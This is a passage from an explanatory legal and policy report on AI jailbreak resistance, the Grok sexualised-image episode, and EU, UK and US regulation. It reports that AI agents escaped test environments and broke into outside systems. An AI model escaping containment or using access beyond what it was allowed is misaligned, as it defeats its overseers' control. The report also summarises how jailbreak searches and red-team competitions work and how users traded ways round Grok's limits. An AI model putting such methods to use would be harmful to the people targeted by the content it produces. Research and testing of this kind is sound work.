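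An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried before one works × attempts needed to check each variant

With 63 successes in 1,000, an attacker would need to try about 16 variants on average to find one that works. If each attempt cost 10 cents and checking a variant took 40 attempts (both invented figures), the search would cost $64. The researchers raise the estimate when the successful variants are very similar, because variants of the same idea don't give an attacker independent chances of success.

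This method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing for either model. An attacker who skipped the quick first check and fully tested every variant would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini.

The choice of method changes the dollar amounts but not the ranking. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the more careful estimate for the same model and domain is $206. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. A law that set a minimum price in dollars would also have to specify the method.

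### What finding none shows

The zeros in the table have a margin of error, which FAR.AI calculates by the Wilson method. When a search of n random variants finds nothing, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 1,003.84 ≈ 0.38%

where z is 1.96, the usual value for 95%. Up to about 0.4% of the variants could therefore be universal jailbreaks. As the software can produce more than 100 million variants, the result is compatible with 380,000 working jailbreaks, and also with none.

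The automated graders missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers judged harmful. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69% and fall short of the threshold. In biology the graders missed a third, so on the same assumption even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model. The misses can't have been entirely even, though, because the graders recognised ten such jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

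Grading errors probably don't explain the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI. When reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen responses from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The test also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Anthropic relies partly on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, but the researchers cite recent work that found this effect disappears as models become more capable.

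The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that the US government restricted Fable 5 over the hacking jailbreak a month before FAR.AI's tests. If FAR.AI had run the same 1,500 variants in early June, it might well have found nothing then too, even though somebody else had a working method.

### How much effort it takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards against more determined attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies reported that his team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, though developers had made them much harder to find. The team had worked for two years with most of the leading companies, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic on its classifiers. It reported the attacks it found and helped to fix the weaknesses they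 exploited. Davies added that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

These findings are consistent with FAR.AI's. A low-effort search for known weaknesses may find nothing in a model that specialists can still break with enough time. A pass mark should therefore state which attacker the safeguard must stop and for how long. Every model Davies's team had tested would fail a requirement of "no universal jailbreak", but "no universal jailbreak within 100 hours of expert effort" would be a testable requirement.

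All four models in FAR.AI's table date from July 2026 or earlier. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt will break a newer model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because a single break need not be a universal jailbreak.

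Gray Swan also ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nearly three-quarters of participants never succeeded. An average over all attempts can therefore understate the risk from a skilled person and overstate it for an ordinary one.

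Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they allow. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The scheme is modelled on CVSS, a scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Such grades would let a regulator treat one easy, widely effective jailbreak as worse than 20 narrow ones.

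### Whether competitors' defences set the standard of care

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested reliably produces harmful help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that a model can meet the standard and still not be secure, but that failing it shows a lack of state-of-the-art security, because several developers already use the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly. These defences include filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal signals.

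Courts have long considered a similar argument in negligence cases. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up storm warnings in time for the captains to seek shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers then. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, still held the owners liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

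Hand decided that common practice could not excuse the owners, because a reliable receiver cost little and could prevent a large loss. Other companies' practices are evidence of what is possible and affordable, but the court decides what care requires. The case therefore doesn't establish that a precaution becomes compulsory once competitors use it.

A person harmed through a jailbreak of a poorly defended model would still have a strong argument. In *The T.J. Hooper*, some owners had receivers and others did not, and the leaderboard shows a similar split among AI developers. Defences exist that work against a known class of attacks, and Anthropic's classifiers now need about 96% less computation than the older design. A developer whose model fails against jailbreaks made from public material can hardly claim that those jailbreaks were unforeseeable.

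The developer could reply that good filters take longer to install than a radio. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated improvement. That is a reasonable defence for a new company, but less so for a large one. Anthropic and OpenAI had put layered defences into products by July 2025, a year before the tests.

Its better reply is that FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so it did not measure over-refusal. The tests included nothing like the older-adult panel for medicine bottles or China's limit on wrongful refusals, and a model that refused every question about chemistry would do well on the chemical tests. This matters for Fable 5, because FAR.AI tested it before Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August. Before treating a competitor's defence as the minimum, a court would need to know how many legitimate users it blocks.

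Four models are also weak evidence of what an industry does. GovAI's August survey is broader and describes how frontier developers carry out five practices: filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring, controlling access and testing before release. If nearly every developer uses a practice, a company that leaves it out will need a good explanation. Matching other developers gives a company only limited protection, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court may still find that all of them did too little.

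### Training for the test and moving to a weaker model

Once a test counts towards a legal or commercial requirement, developers have a reason to train for it. FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. That was responsible, but a developer could block only the jailbreaks in the report and leave similar ones working. If it were then retested on the same jailbreaks, its score would improve more than its security.

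Test designers can make this harder. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. FAR.AI can draw new variants from the same pool, and it plans to revise its standard as attacks change. Neither approach helps much against a completely new kind of attack, so a regulator would have to update the test regularly, and a developer that passed an old version could claim less credit for it each year.

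Attackers can also switch products. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. By its own figures, if SpaceXAI alone brought Grok 4.5 up to the level of Fable 5, the cost of the cheapest universal jailbreak among the four models would rise from $58 to $278. If Google also did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost would rise to more than $14,000, so most of the benefit comes only when the last weak model improves.

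In a lawsuit, each of the two developers could therefore point to the other's product and argue that better safeguards on its own product would have changed little. If a court accepted this argument from both, neither would have a reason to improve. A minimum standard for every developer would remove this excuse, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could start by requiring one for the models they buy. But a purchasing rule would affect only companies that want government customers, and a minimum standard for hosted services would not cover private copies of open-weight models.

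## Grok's sexualised image editing

Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked the Grok chatbot to undress women and children in photographs, and in many cases it did so and posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI, which made Grok and owned X, has since become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

### From "spicy mode" to the surge

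In August 2025 xAI introduced a Spicy Mode for sexual content, according to the technology news site TechSpot. On 24 December Musk announced that X users could edit images and videos with Grok. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that users didn't need permission from the person who had posted the picture.

X users could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok's account and request a change, and the account would post the altered picture publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

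Several researchers estimated how many of the images were sexualised, including Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed* for the non-profit AI Forensics, and Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who monitored the account for a day.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | A Google model labelled 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
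| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and staff checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images (65%) |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours from 5 to 6 January | Analysis of the account's output | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

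The two large totals differ partly because the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center also counted men and children and included anyone in swimwear. Neither checked for consent, so some images may show willing or invented people. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster. Although that figure covers requests of every kind, it suggests few people were editing pictures of themselves.

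The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, who checked the images of apparent minors by hand, found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000 images. At that rate, 4.4 million images would include about 6,600. Bouchaud's sample came mostly from the days before the surge, and the report warns against generalising from it.

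### What xAI and X could have expected

This kind of misuse was well known. "Nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, had existed for years, as OPB's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A developer that followed NIST's advice to study similar products would have found these examples quickly.

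Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Reuters in January that the group had warned about Grok in August 2025. It had said that xAI's image generator was essentially a nudification tool that people would eventually use against others.

xAI's own instructions to the model made this more likely. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports for the Associated Press on a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general quotes them. They told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage. Instructions like these reduce over-refusal, because people often call adult women girls. They are a poor fit for a tool that alters photographs of strangers, where a wrong guess about age could produce an image of child abuse.

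Few people were working to catch such mistakes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images. But OPB reports that in 2025 Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, although both companies digitally watermarked the results as AI-made. xAI had not adopted such a standard by March 2026.

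A more important difference was that xAI had connected its tool to a social network. Grok delivered its pictures to an audience, often in threads where the person shown would see them. An assessment of the image model alone would have missed that part of the harm. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that no earlier tool had been as easy to use or reached as many people. This weakens any argument that Grok added little risk because nudify apps already offered the same thing.

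### Plain requests and bypassed safeguards

Much of the evidence concerns requests that Grok simply granted. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked for a harmless edit, such as being shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexual or degrading changes, and Grok complied in all these examples. It also accepted openly worded requests for terrorist imagery, which Bouchaud took as a sign that xAI wasn't filtering inputs properly. A brief test before launch, using photographs of adult volunteers, would probably have revealed the problem.

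Other users had to get around limits. Virginia alleges that people openly traded jailbreaks for the few restrictions Grok had on sexual images, and that the companies were slow to respond. Users of the messaging app Telegram also exchanged tips, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

None of the published counts separates jailbreaks from plain requests, but the difference matters in law. Krook would let a developer blame the user only if the user had defeated adequate safeguards with a sophisticated jailbreak. A user whose plain request is granted hasn't defeated any safeguards. In November 2026 SpaceXSI said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that it bans or reports people who try to break its safeguards. This addresses the complaint about jailbreaks better than the one about plain requests.

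### Restrictions and what still worked

Musk first responded publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's managers knew.

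From 8 January, X only let paying users make images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still undress people in images, and Grok's website continued to produce graphic images for free, according to Harrison Dupré. Virginia argues that the change merely made the abuse profitable. Payment does make users easier to trace, which may deter some of them, but it doesn't stop subscribers from making these images.

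X announced on 14 January that, under a stricter rule, the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X and xAI would also block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues later found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction on editing didn't extend to the separate Grok app and website, which reporters from several outlets found still generated realistic nude images of real people, including in the UK.

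A rule about clothing is easy to write but doesn't address consent, and most of these images are abusive because the subject didn't consent. Blocking by location doesn't protect people in countries where such images are illegal if the user requesting them is in a country where they are legal. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects hadn't consented, so the model didn't have to infer the lack of consent.

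The commentator Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. Harrison Dupré reports that xAI countersued, alleging that she had violated its terms of service.

### The European duty to assess risks before launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 34, the assessment must cover the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" in areas such as fundamental rights, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation of their services. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate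 and effective measures against the risks they find.

A platform can break the Digital Services Act before anyone suffers harm, by launching a risky feature without assessing it. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened a case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether X had sent the Commission a separate report on those features before deploying them.

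X had published annual risk reports by then, but Vergnolle finds that none of the three so far mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on the platform a "low risk item". X evidently expected people to try to get round its controls, but was confident that the controls would work. The reports' sections on protecting minors deal mostly with checking users' ages, which wouldn't help a child whose photograph an adult had altered.

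The Commission has been strict about other companies' risk assessments. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. In preliminary findings, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". If a generic assessment can lead to a fine, X will have difficulty defending one that leaves out Grok, unless it can show that the duty to assess risks did not cover Grok.

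The Commission had not decided the Grok case by early December 2026. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A European ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether a new rule will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones. The Grok case is an unusually easy test of enforcement because hardly anyone disputes that the images of children are illegal.

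### Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, sets out similar duties under the act in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). A platform must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content, and another before any significant change to the service. It must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It must remove such content swiftly once it becomes aware of it.

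The word "proportionate" allows for safeguards that sometimes fail. Ofcom has to judge whether X took appropriate steps, so a single illegal image wouldn't prove a breach. Millions of images made in response to plain requests are much stronger evidence of one, especially if a simple restriction could have prevented many of them.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to an AI-made image shared on a social network, because the image counts as user content. It adds that a chatbot falls outside the act if it lets people interact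 only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

An app that makes nude images doesn't meet the last of those conditions, so standalone chatbots aren't entirely exempt. But Ofcom has warned that the law limits what it can do about chatbots that produce sexual deepfakes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X could therefore satisfy Ofcom by restricting Grok's public account while the same model kept making the images in private. That would reduce the public humiliation, but users could still save the pictures and share them elsewhere.

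On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age verification could still open pornography on X under certain conditions, and X fixed this. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no findings on X's duties to protect children from such material and may return to them. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties on illegal content, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

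### Action by American states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI two days later to stop the creation and distribution of these images. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) notes that creating or distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime and also accuses the company of breaking the state's civil laws. Bonta also relied on a law against deepfake pornography that had been in force for only two weeks, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). Unlike the European duties, these laws focus more on what the company made or helped to spread than on how well it had assessed the risk.

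The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* carries a February Reuters interview in which Bonta said xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers. His office was still talking to the company and wanted confirmation that the illegal conduct had stopped.

Attorneys general from 35 states, territories and the District of Columbia also wrote to xAI. According to the Washington State Attorney General, they demanded that the company ensure Grok was "no longer capable" of producing such images and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. No known safeguard can fully meet the first demand. The second is practical, and a court could treat it as a reasonable alternative design, since X controlled both the photographs and the editing tool. But that user control wouldn't protect someone whose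 picture a stranger had uploaded.

Virginia and Oregon, two of the states in that group, sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX of promoting Grok and X as safe while knowingly leaving out obviously necessary safeguards (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia also alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were false or misleading, because the app and website still made the images. To win on that point, Virginia must show that the statements misled consumers, which is easier than proving what level of protection the company owed the people in the pictures.

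Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and for any profits the companies made from the alleged violations. The penalty will depend on whether the court counts each statement, each user or each image as a violation.

People shown in the images have sued separately. Three Tennessee teenagers are seeking damages for emotional distress. xAI asked a federal judge in San José, California, to halt a proposed class action while it sought a transfer to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

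### The legal risk of testing for child abuse images

A red team can test whether a model will give bomb instructions by asking for them and keeping the answer as evidence, but if it asks for a sexual image of a child and the safeguard fails, the testers may have committed a crime. English law treats generating such an image as making it, even if the child doesn't exist. American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess one, including a realistic computer-generated one. It allows a defence for someone who has one or two and promptly destroys or reports them, but a red team would be trying to produce them and might need hundreds of attempts to measure a failure rate.

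Outsiders often learn about a safeguard failure only after users have found it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

The UK government proposed a remedy in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model will generate these images. Authorised testers would not risk prosecution if they worked under set conditions. The provision also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

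This would let an independent body check a developer's claims before a model's release, and it would weaken the excuse that testing was illegal. But it permits testing without requiring it, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory for developers. British authorisation also gives no protection under American law, so a tester in London might be able to send engineers in California a failure rate but not the images it was based on.

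The legal risk doesn't explain why xAI failed to stop the rest of the abuse, because most of the sexualised images were of adults, and a developer can lawfully test an editing tool on photographs of consenting adults. A rule against undressing any real person also protects children, without the tool having to estimate their ages. Developers would still need authorised testing to find out whether a jailbreak could defeat that rule for images of children.

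## European Union law on foreseeable misuse and defective software

The European Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act concerns what a platform spreads, but two other European laws apply to AI products themselves. The AI Act requires developers to look for certain foreseeable risks and reduce them, and regulators can enforce it before anyone suffers harm. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use when deciding how safe it should have been.

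### Intended purpose and high-risk systems

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider, usually the developer, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition resembles the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 but adds interaction with other systems. A provider may therefore have to consider what another company's AI agent could do with its product.

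Both definitions matter most for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update this assessment with what it learns after release. It must then eliminate or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give customers the information they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the provider doesn't have to make misuse impossible, because the duty covers only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or information.

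These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An intended purpose is easy to define for a tool built for one job. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can describe who will use it, on what data and for which decisions, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't. If the developer describes the purpose as "help with any lawful task", that includes recruitment and credit scoring, and the assistant starts to look like a high-risk system. If it describes the purpose as "drafting text", much of what customers do every day is technically misuse. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos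 raised this objection in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), arguing that developers don't build generative AI for a specific context and that its openness allows use on an unprecedented scale.

### Excluding uses in the terms of service

The Commission's draft guidelines try to stop providers from exploiting this flexibility. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

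If a developer's terms forbid customers to rank job applicants with its assistant, but a video on its website shows a manager doing so, the assistant is high-risk under the draft. The developer may avoid that classification if it removes the video and repeats the exclusion in its instructions and sales material, even though some managers will ignore the rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that overcoming it "may set a high bar".

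The draft relies on the distinction between intended purpose and misuse but also blurs it. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose is. A foreseeable high-risk use counts as intended if the provider tolerates it, and as misuse if the provider properly excludes it. But if an assistant has no other high-risk use, excluding this one means that Article 9 does not apply to the assistant at all, and neither does the article's duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse.

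In that case the duty may move to the customer. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations, so a manager who ranks applicants despite the ban could make their employer the provider. That places responsibility on whoever chose the new use, but a firm of 20 people is much less able to test a model than the company that trained it.

Fraud and weapon-making aren't on the list of high-risk uses, which consists of lawful activities that need special care. Article 9 therefore covers them only as possible misuses of a system that is high-risk for another reason.

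The guidelines also have little legal force so far. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but there was no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Systemic risk

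For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act largely replaces intended purpose with an assessment of what the model can do. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they have actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects on people's health, safety or rights, public security or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the model. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

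Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. Red-teaming, which NIST only recommends, is therefore compulsory in the EU for the most capable models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

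Article 55 doesn't specify how well a safeguard must resist a jailbreak. The most detailed guidance is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, governments and campaigners. Companies may sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. Following the code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

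### From a list of risks to a decision on release

Companies that sign the code begin by listing the risks their model could create. They must consider similar models, past incidents and near misses. NIST similarly recommends that developers study proxy models. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

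Ordinary fraud isn't one of the four specified systemic risks. Developers must still consider risks to mental health and economic security, and from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but they need to pursue a risk further only if it meets the definition of systemic risk. A developer could argue that invoice fraud doesn't, since much weaker models can also write a convincing email. That argument is harder to make if an advanced model can run a thousand such frauds by itself.

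Signatories write scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise. They then gather outside information, which can include interviews with experts and vulnerable people. OpenAI's consultation with clinicians would count, as would interviews with former patients.

Signatories must next run tests using methods that are at least state of the art, and some of the tests must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. Signatories use the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs in euros, or just a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable for rare catastrophes, but it makes different companies' estimates hard to compare.

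Before release, the company compares the risk with limits that it set and justified in advance. It must add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for the possibility that someone will get around its safeguards. Suppose a company decides it can tolerate 100 successful attempts a year to obtain a certain kind of dangerous help. It expects 3,000 attempts, and in its tests 2% succeed, which would mean 60 a year. If its earlier tests found only half of the successes that later occurred in real use, the better estimate is 120, and the company should strengthen the safeguards or hold back the model. (All these figures are invented.)

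The company then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. The report compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than those in NIST's advice, which leaves them up to the developer.

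### How robust a safeguard must be

The code's central requirement on jailbreaks is that safeguards be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure"; it gives jailbreaking and retraining the model as examples. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree. The code also requires companies to take account of how they release a model, so a company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on a filter that any user could delete.

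Other wording in the code also supports the reading that it accepts safeguards can fail. Assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable rather than zero. The code also includes a safety margin for circumvented safeguards, which would be pointless if it expected them never to fail.

The Code of Practice also encourages precise methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", while acknowledging that these methods take more work. Under that principle, Anthropic's decision to loosen Fable 5's biology filter wouldn't automatically count as a step backwards, but the company would have to show that the remaining risk was still acceptable.

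The code does not define the kind of attacker that safeguards against jailbreaks should resist. For theft of a model's weights, it describes one type of outsider that companies should defend against, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Without a similar description for jailbreaks, a company could consider its safeguard "sufficiently robust" whether it resists an unskilled user for an hour or a team of specialists for 100 hours.

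The definition of "state of the art" limits that freedom. The code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the approach that providers of such models accept as the best available. Companies will often have to reach at least the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. As in the *T.J. Hooper* case, matching common practice may not be enough. But the forefront of research also includes techniques that no company has yet tried on a product with millions of users, and a developer could reasonably object to a duty to adopt every promising one.

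### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She added, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques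 de sécurité*, that not every provider had received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A company that doesn't reply can receive another request and then a fine.

The most serious cases so far concern the developers' own tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was "high time" for such providers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

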